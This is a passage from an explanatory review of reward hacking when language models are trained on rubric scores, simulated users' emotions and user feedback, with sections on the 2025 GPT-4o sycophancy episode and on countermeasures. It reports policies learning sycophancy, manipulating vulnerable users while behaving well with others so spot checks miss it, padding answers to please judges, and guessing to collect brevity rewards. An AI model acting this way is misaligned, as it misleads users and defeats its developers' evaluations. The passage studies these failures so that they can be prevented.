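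In *RAR^2* (2026), experts compared two policies trained on rubrics, one with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards* and one with a newer method meant to make the rubrics more reliable. They preferred the newer policy on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the older one on 9. On PRBench, a set of professional questions, the newer policy won 79 to 18. Changing a rubric reward can therefore produce improvements that people recognise, but the comparison doesn't show whether either policy was better than the original model. For the medical run in which the panel reversed its preference, Mahmoud and colleagues don't report any test in which doctors compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

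## Rewards for open conversation

Conversations are harder to reward than single answers because the same reply can suit one person and harm another, an early question may prove useful only several turns later, and the real result may come after the conversation ends. The student who wrote late at night about her exams might thank the model and still tell nobody. Developers therefore train on signals that arrive sooner, but a policy can raise each of these signals without helping anyone.

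| Signal | What it measures | How a policy can gain without helping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of a single reply | Whether someone likes the reply at that moment | Agreeing, flattering, or answering confidently when it should have asked a question |
| The user's next message | Whether the user sounds satisfied | Sounding useful enough to earn thanks before the user has tried the advice |
| A simulated user's state | A model's estimate of how an invented person feels | Telling the simulated user what it is set up to like |
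| Success at a task | Whether a record, such as a booking, is as required | Completing the task while ignoring wishes that the check leaves out |

### Reading a user's reaction

Developers who train on the user's next message have to interpret it. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses keywords that express sentiment, and shrinks the reward when the user changes the subject, because the message may then be unrelated to the last reply. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first asks a model whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It doesn't count sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort, or moving on without comment.

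*WildReward* (2026) also treats "Okay, next question" as unclear, but lets the labelling model judge the reply's quality itself in such cases, so the reward is again a model's opinion.

Real users' reactions contain information that a general grader lacks. A complaint that a recipe contains meat, for example, tells the model something about that particular user. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements over strong baselines from training on users' own conversations and written feedback. Its experiments used a fixed set of past conversations, so the policy could not influence the reactions it learned from. The paper predicts larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its users, but such a model could influence their reactions.

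### RLVER and the simulated user

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, replaced the real user with a simulated one and used its feelings as the reward. The name stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. Their simulator, SAGE, came from the same group at Tencent and runs on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each simulated user has a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that the policy can't see. Training works as follows:

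1. The simulated user brings up a problem, such as a quarrel with a colleague.
2. The policy replies.
3. The simulator works through set questions about what the reply expresses, whether it fits the hidden intention and how this person would feel. It then changes an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by between −10 and +10.
4. The simulator writes the user's next message in a mood that matches the new score.
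5. The exchange continues until the user is fully satisfied, gives up or reaches the turn limit.
6. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. When the policy reasoned before each reply, the average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 with PPO and to 72.0 with GRPO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 82.4. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9% in the PPO run, and accuracy on MATH500 dropped only slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%.

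The main test used the same kind of simulated user as the training. The PPO model scored 59.6 with a more reserved version, which reveals less and responds well only to replies that address its hidden intention. A model trained on the reserved version scored only 44.7 on this harder test. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from.

### Is a repeatable emotion score a correct one?

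Wang and colleagues call the reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through fixed reasoning steps, based on the simulated user's written personality, history and goal. They describe the scores as deterministic. The simulator also writes out the user's thoughts, so a developer can read why a score fell, which is an advantage over a reward model that gives only a single number.

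The emotion score is still DeepSeek-V3's prediction of how a person would feel. If DeepSeek-V3 overestimates how good flattery makes people feel, a deterministic score will repeat that error every time. The simulated user has no feelings apart from the score, so the score is accurate only if it predicts how real people would react.

The evidence for that prediction is weaker than it first looks. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAGE's scores correlate at 0.82 with a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess counselling relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire based on the simulated user's thoughts, so the result mainly shows that the model is consistent.

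A more useful check compared the simulator with people. Four annotators judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall at 100 points in conversations. The simulator matched the majority judgment 90% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. But the annotators were guessing at an invented person's feelings, and the check came before RLVER, so it didn't cover replies from a policy trained to score well with the simulator.

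*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested trained policies on simulated users who manipulate, escalate or demand unconditional validation. The PPO policy was better than the untrained model at improving the simulated user's mood, with an average final score of 0.963 against 0.761. The two didn't differ significantly on a separate measure of how well a model tracks the user's emotional state.

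### Users who want to hear that they are right

Some of RLVER's 500 simulated users want the policy to analyse their problem critically or help them reflect, while 66 want to hear that they weren't at fault and 57 want praise. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts the last two groups, 24.6% of the users, as seeking validation.

A minority can be enough to change how a policy treats everyone. Suppose that taking the user's side raises the final score by 8 points for these users and lowers it by 2 for the others. The policy can't tell them apart, so the average effect is

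$$0.246\times 8-0.754\times 2\approx +0.5$$

and taking the user's side pays even though three quarters of users would rather it didn't.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with GRPO in RLVER's setup, but used their own simulator model. Across runs, they varied only the share of validation-seekers, from 0% to 50%. They then gave the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. In half of the posts, the Reddit community had decided the poster was at fault. A judge model marked whether each reply told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

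The untrained model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left this at 34% to 36%, and each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by about 3 points, or by about 4 with a second judge. Over the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose only slightly less for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong (11.1 points) than for those who made no request (12.7 points).

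The policy hadn't lost the ability to tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues show this with two quantities from signal-detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, $F$ the share of at-fault posters, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

where $d'$ measures how well the model separates the groups, and a lower $c$ means that it endorses more readily. The untrained model had $H=0.61$ and $F=0.34$, which gives $d'=0.69$. If $d'$ stays the same while $F$ rises by 12.7 points to 0.47, $H$ should rise to about 0.73. With RLVER's own mix of users, it rose to between 0.67 and 0.78. The trained models set a lower bar for agreeing with anyone.

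When the policy could read the user's goal during training, it instead learned to take the side of validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less than the untrained model did. Williams and Carroll (2024) had found a more harmful version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where policies trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate the users who were vulnerable to it, even when these were only 2% of the total. The policies behaved properly with everyone else, so a spot check of ordinary conversations would probably miss the manipulation.

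The rise in endorsement also appeared when a judge that couldn't see the hidden intentions rated the conversations instead, so it doesn't depend on the emotion score. Existing tests of sycophancy and empathy barely detected it. But the experiments mainly used one 7-billion-parameter model, and runs with the same settings differed a lot. Two runs with RLVER's mix raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13.4 and 6.4 points. Endorsement rose less in Tencent's released GRPO model, by 3.1 or 5.6 points over its base model, depending on the judge.

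### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model learning to please its users is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI called all of this behaviour sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled.

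OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes behind a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

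OpenAI's tests before the release wrongly indicated that the model was ready. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were positive.

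By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

This episode wasn't a failure of RLVR, because the added reward measured preferences. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward consisted of, so we can't tell whether a correctness check would have prevented the problem. The episode is still relevant to other rewards called "verifiable". A program can count thumbs-up clicks perfectly, but the count measures approval, and so does a simulated user's emotion score.

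### Approval now and benefit later

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied whether users approve of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, that don't benefit them. They had a model rate 1.5 million conversations for the risk of leaving users with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, and severe distortion of beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk.

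Some users later regretted sending messages that the model had written for them. "I should have listened to my own intuition," one wrote. But most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so asking users again after a month wouldn't reliably reveal the harm. The data can't show that the ratings caused anything, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

Time spent with a chatbot is also a poor measure of how much it benefits the user. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users and found that those who kept up heavier use reported slightly lower well-being later. The indirect associations were tiny, between −0.02 and −0.03, and don't establish that the chatbots caused the lower well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier work that linked longer conversations with more loneliness and emotional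 dependence, also with small effects.

Approval and benefit can also go together. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people reported that constant validation had isolated them or left them unable to trust any feedback, while others described improvements in their mental health. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) randomly assigned people to use a well-being app for six weeks or to a control group without it. Those given the app used it on 3.5 days a week on average, more than the required two, and their sense of belonging improved while the control group's stayed fairly flat.

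Researchers can measure longer-term benefit, but a trial that gives one result per person after six weeks is far too slow to serve as the reward. They could use such a trial to test a finished model, or to check whether a quicker signal predicts benefit.

### Do simulated users prepare a model for real ones?

Simulated users can supply enough conversations for training, and Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the resulting skill carries over to people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter assistant on conversations with simulated users. Two judge models scored each completed conversation. Unlike the assistant, they were given the user's goal. The researchers varied only the simulated user, which was either an ordinary language model told to play a user or the same model fine-tuned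 on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

These are the judges' average scores, out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

Testing only with the role-player would show a gain of 20 points for the assistant trained with it, and no reason to prefer the fine-tuned user as a simulator. That gain disappeared when 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants at once, choosing the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%.

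On WildBench, giving the role-player varied personalities and real opening messages helped, but not enough to match the fine-tuned user. A larger fine-tuned user brought a significant gain, but a larger role-player model did not. Role-players tend to be cooperative and well organised, and a more capable model may just play that kind of user more fluently.

This is encouraging for training with simulated users, provided the simulation is based on how people really behave. It also fits *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), in which 451 people and 31 simulators did the same customer-service tasks, and the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. But the people in Suh and colleagues' study chose the reply they liked at that moment, so the study gives little evidence of whether anyone was better off later.

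### Giving credit to the right reply

A single reward for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped. Suppose a simulated user starts with an emotion score of 50, and three replies change it by +9, −8 and +9. The final score is 60, which gives a reward of 0.60. If that is above the group's average, GRPO reinforces all three replies equally, including the one that lowered the score.

Rewarding each reply for its immediate effect would fix this case and spoil others. The second reply might have been a hard question that made the third one possible. A compromise is to credit each reply with everything that happened from that point on. If $e_t$ is the score after reply $t$ and $T$ is the last reply, the changes add up to

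$$e_T-e_{t-1}$$

which gives the three replies +10, +1 and +9. The upsetting reply gets the least credit but isn't punished, because the conversation recovered.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses a finer comparison for agents that operate software. It groups turns from different conversations that started from the same state, and credits each turn by how its result compares with the group's average. For example, in four attempts at a flight booking, the customer might have given a date but no budget. If the two attempts that ask about the budget succeed and the two that book immediately fail, asking gets +0.5 and booking gets −0.5, on top of the credit for the whole conversation. This works when a computer system records the state, but open conversations, such as two about a divorce, will almost never reach the same state.

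*MIMESIS* (2026) instead gets information about individual replies from the simulated user, turning its thoughts and reactions into coaching notes for the policy to learn from. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a project in which a mid-sized open model beat proprietary ones when trained with the best combination of turn-level and conversation-level rewards. Tests with real people confirmed the result.

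Better credit assignment doesn't correct flawed scores from a reward model, though. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy on whole simulated conversations, rewarding it with the average of a reward model's scores for its replies. The policy learned some of the same tricks as in training on single replies, such as asking several questions at once or offering the user a menu of options.

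### Conversations with a checkable outcome

Defenders of RLVR can reply that many conversations have a purpose that a program can check. For example, if a customer wants to exchange a medium shirt for a large one, the shop's records will show afterwards whether the right exchange was made. If the reward were the customer's satisfaction, a policy could earn it by claiming that a failed exchange had gone through. Checking the records would catch the false claim even if the customer was satisfied.

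This is a sound reward for that part of the conversation, and it solves two of the problems above. The standard doesn't depend on the customer's mood, and the result is available as soon as the conversation ends. The task is also easy to repeat on a copy of the shop's system.

The simulated customer remains a weak point. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tests, varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with people in four countries on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. The record of each exchange is correct, but a policy can learn to depend on customers who explain themselves unusually well.

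Making the simulated customers less clear doesn't seem to fix this. *Not Every User Says It All* withheld part of each customer's message from the agent during training, but the resulting agents served customers whose messages were incomplete no better than agents trained on full messages did. Some of the missing information was necessary for the task, and asking again recovered little of it.

The check also covers only what someone put into it. In the study, 451 people rated the agents on eight qualities, and the rule-based rewards missed much of what they reported. A policy rewarded for completed bookings gets no reward for mentioning that a ticket is non-refundable, or for slowing down when a customer sounds unsure about the date.

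## Countermeasures and how far they work

Most remedies for reward hacking correct only one fault. Over time, a policy can learn the weak points of a fixed rubric, and a generated rubric may have missing or vague criteria. Two sensible rewards can conflict when added together, and a judge may prefer writing that experts dislike. In the second half of 2026, researchers published a remedy for each of these faults. Older measures such as KL penalties and early stopping are less specific and mostly limit the harm from reward hacking.

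### Dropping criteria at random

Many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn the same credit on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout*, from Scale AI, makes that credit unreliable. At each training step, it randomly drops 30% or 50% of each prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. The same criteria apply to all outputs in a GRPO group, so their scores stay comparable.

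If an output's mark on criterion $k$ is $\delta_k$ above the group's average, and the criterion has weight $w_k$, the output's lead is the sum of $w_k\delta_k$. Dropping each criterion with probability $f$ makes that lead random, with

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

The mean score shrinks by the same factor for every output, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for outputs that lead because of one criterion. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. At $f=0.5$, both keep an average lead of 2 points. But the single-criterion lead is either 0 or 4, while the broader lead stays between 1 and 3 seven times out of eight. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

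Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers on two benchmarks not used in training: HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives Sonnet's scores, and "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
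| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Criteria dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. Without dropout, the policy's answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

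The medical gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The largest, 3.0 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter policy with half of the criteria dropped, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The science gains are larger, although they also come from single runs.

Dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to represent quality. Dropout is also weaker when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria require the same fact, dropping each one half the time removes all three in only one of eight steps on average. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all but one pair of runs, where it scored 1.1 points lower. The 2.8-point gain again came from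 the 4-billion-parameter medical policy.

Dropout needs no extra judge calls, so there is little reason not to try it. But it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing and vague criteria before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric for a request.
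2. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the user. It also names the defect.
3. A verifier model marks the answer. If the answer passes everything, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the criteria so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the valid criteria survive.

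The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location given for Paris.

The team tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, counting how often a rubric gave the better answer the higher score. Unrefined rubrics from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were right 70.1% of the time. Refining them by comparing good answers, as in *Chasing the Tail*, raised this to 74.0%, and RubricArmor raised it to 77.1%. Most of the gain disappeared when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer (71.7%), or wrote answers without deliberate defects (72.8%).

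Using a stronger model to write the rubric sometimes helped more than repairing a weaker model's rubric. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one, repair raised the score of Gemini's rubrics from 62.1% to 73.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics scored 83.5% before repair. A stronger model can probably solve the problem and write the answer into the criteria. On a set that tests for subtle departures from instructions, DeepSeek's rubrics started no better than Gemini's, and repair added six points.

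Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 real chat requests. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The weakest policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 15.6 to 24.3, compared with 22.8 using the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*. The strongest policy's score rose from 40.0 to 42.4, only slightly higher than the 42.2 from a simple checklist method.

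These runs were too short to show whether the repaired rubrics resist reward hacking. Three passes over 2,000 requests, at 128 requests per update, come to about 47 updates. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, quality started to fall only after about 200 steps.

RubricArmor also repairs only what its quality judge flags as a defect, and by default the same model is used as both attacker and judge. Failure rates in Qin and colleagues' tests depended heavily on which model made the final check, so a different quality judge might lead to quite different repairs.

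### When two sensible rewards conflict

Developers often add a second reward to discourage padding, as in the length penalties for captions. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) shows that adding a second reward can ruin a policy even when both rewards correctly measure something useful.

Suppose a policy can answer a mathematics problem in two ways. If it guesses in a few words, it always earns a point for brevity, but its answer is correct only 10% of the time. If it works the problem out, its answer is correct 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time, and these short answers are always correct.

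| Strategy | Right | Short | Sum of the two rewards | Brevity counts only if right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.100 |
| Work it out | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.505 |

Adding together rewards for brevity and correctness favours guessing because a short answer is easier to produce than a correct one. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model that includes both guessing and working problems out, GRPO's average update eventually leads the policy to guess every time, even if it starts out mostly working problems out.

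Giving brevity less weight doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity do favor working out the answer, which earns 0.83, over guessing, which earns 0.19. But if a problem is so hard that all eight answers are wrong, and only one of them is a short guess, the rewards are 0.1 and seven zeros. The guess then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if brevity had full weight.

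Their remedy is a gate, which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. If $R_P$ is the primary reward, $R_A$ the secondary one and $\lambda$ the weight of the secondary one, the combined reward is

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the reward is 1 for a correct short answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the last column of the table above. The next table shows the training results. "Solved" means at least one of four attempts was right, and length is in tokens.

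| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B, solved | Length | Qwen3-4B, solved | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Gate | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

Policies trained on the equal sum wrote little more than a guess. The gate kept most of the accuracy and shortened the answers by a third or more. The team also tried three rewards at once, adding one for negative answers. Dropping rewards at random didn't prevent the collapse, which makes sense because it doesn't make the easy rewards any harder to earn.

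The gate works only if the developer knows which reward to trust. To choose one, Li and colleagues train the policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and pick the reward that changes it least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that an easily exploited reward pushes the policy towards outputs it almost never produced before. This method selected the correctness reward in every test, but they warn that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward.

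That warning matters most for open-ended tasks, where the most trustworthy reward may be a model judge's rubric score. If the judge gives high scores to a habit the policy already has, such as praising its own work, the policy could exploit this without changing much. All the published tests are on mathematics and code, where programs check the answers. They are strong evidence for those tasks, but nobody has shown that the gate works when a judge checks the main condition.

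### Fitting the grader to expert writing

More criteria won't help if the grader's standard for good writing is wrong. In Meta's *Aligning Autoresearch*, model judges usually preferred machine-written paper sections to the experts' originals. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on Meta's September post about the work, adds that the two versions were about the same length and that the machine-written one won every time when GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each section. Those criteria tended to reward breadth and penalise authors for deliberate omissions.

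Meta's remedy is to test the grader on expert-written sections. A program compares their rubric scores with those of machine-written sections, and Meta revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert sections score higher. In an early trial on five held-out papers, the expert sections went from 4.2 points behind the machine-written ones to 2.76 points ahead over seven rounds of revision. Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the new rubrics, using 2,243 sections from 561 papers, and repeated the process to find weaknesses in the improved model.

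Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem", meaning the bland text that models tend to produce. According to Novaknown, this claim is based on 38 human judgments. In blind comparisons using their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2. Readers of stories preferred the trained model 19 times to 1.

The main weakness of this evidence is that every judgment compared the trained model with the untrained one, and none compared it with an expert's writing or a leading commercial model. The judgments therefore show a clear improvement but not how good the writing became. The small number of judgments is less of a problem. If the two models were equally good and the judgments independent, a result as lopsided as 16 to 2 would occur less than once in 700 attempts.

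The claim of near-human writing rests on Meta's own rubrics, on which human writing scores 10 by definition. The trained model scored 9.6 on paper sections and 8.2 on stories, but Meta acknowledges that the rubrics may favour its model. Even on these rubrics, the method largely failed on Wikipedia articles, where training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. "Solved" is therefore far too strong. Still, testing a grader on good human writing before training with it is a sensible precaution that other teams could adopt.

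### Stronger judges and groups of judges

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for the policy to exploit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B greatly reduced exploitation, but Liu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B too. Strong judges are also expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token, so *Rubric Dropout* used it only for periodic checks.

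Better rubrics can partly make up for a weaker judge. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer 71.5% of the time with RubricArmor's repaired rubrics, compared with 65.6% for the stronger GPT-4.1 with the unrepaired ones. Developers repair the rubric only once per prompt, whereas they would have to run a stronger judge on every output in training.

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.1% of bad answers, but if they share the same weakness, all three still accept 10%, and the policy can learn to write more answers of that kind. Li and colleagues conclude from earlier work that ensembles of reward models reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members share systematic errors. The earlier work dates from 2024 and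 concerns learned reward models rather than judges with rubrics.

Judges can share weaknesses too. Answers that fooled GPT-OSS-120B in Liu and colleagues' experiments also fooled GPT-4.1. Both are OpenAI models, so a group from different companies might have done better. Each extra judge still adds to the cost of marking throughout training.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the changes are good or bad. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked much like early stopping, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments it didn't prevent collapse.

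Li and colleagues cite a further limit of the KL penalty, which applies when errors in the reward are rare but very large. Suppose the starting model writes a certain output once in a million attempts. Raising that to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If a reward model overrates the output by 100 points, the average reward rises by about 1, so even a fairly strong penalty wouldn't prevent the change. Rubric scores usually have a maximum, which rules out errors of that size, but a policy can still gain from many small ones.

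Early stopping is simple, but at the right moment it can work better than training longer with dropout. In all six rows of the *Rubric Dropout* table, the peak score without dropout is higher than the late score with either amount of dropout. This comparison slightly favors early stopping, because a peak picked from many noisy scores is partly luck, but on science the difference is at least 10 points for every model.

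Knowing when to stop training is difficult because the training judge's score keeps rising. Grading a sample of answers with a stronger judge every 20 steps takes much less compute than using that judge throughout, and the self-internalization gap may serve as a warning without a stronger judge. Neither is a complete safeguard. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the stronger judge's scores also kept rising, so they would have given no reason to stop.

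### Keeping the checks that a program can make

Many open-ended tasks have parts that a program can check. For a party invitation, a gate could withhold all credit if the date or address is wrong and leave the tone to a judge. A policy couldn't then make up for a wrong date with charming prose, but it could still learn to exploit the judge's preferences about tone. Negative-Only Policy Optimization also avoids rewarding outputs just for passing partial checks, since it learns only from the outputs that fail them.

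In an experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch*, using a model judge instead of tests to select training data led to much worse results. The experiment turned coding tasks into conversations with a simulated user and rewarded the policy when its final program passed tests. Training used only conversations in which a strong model usually succeeded and a weak one usually failed. When tests determined success for this selection, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0 over three coding benchmarks after training. When a model judge determined it, the average was 25.0, even though the judge could compare each program with a correct solution. On ordinary single-turn problems, the model trained on the judge's selection scored 28.0, below the untrained model's 36.8.

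The judge in this experiment selected the training tasks but didn't supply the reward, so the result is weak evidence about mixing the two kinds of reward. Weng and colleagues' results with a mixed reward are more direct evidence, though the reward's program checks may explain much of the gain.

### Which remedies people have tested

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other models:

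| Remedy | Extra cost | How the researchers measured success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric Dropout | None | Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RubricArmor | Up to seven rounds of model calls per rubric, before training | Labelled pairs of answers, then scores from GPT-4.1 |
| Gate with a trusted reward | A 300-step training run for each reward | Programs |
| Meta's expert-aligned rubrics | Expert examples and repeated revision of the instructions | Scores from GPT-5.6 and 38 human judgments |
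| Stronger judge | 20 to 25 times the price per token, in one comparison | Mostly scores from other models |
| Early stopping | Regular grading by a stronger judge | Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench-Hard, which the dropout and RubricArmor teams both used, but a model decides whether each answer meets them. Some of the better human evidence is for older countermeasures. For example, Stiennon and colleagues had people judge the summaries produced under a weaker KL penalty.

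New human evaluation remains the best protection against a flaw that every model judge shares. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, a published paper's author reads three follow-up papers by different agents, in random order and without knowing which agent wrote which, and assesses their quality. The project then compares the author's judgments with its automated grades, which use rubrics written before the agents' papers.

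Human evaluation is too slow to guide a whole training run. Reliably detecting a 60% preference for one model over another takes about 200 comparisons, so testing every 20 steps of a 600-step run would take about 6,000. Developers will probably use model judges to choose a checkpoint and human raters to test it.
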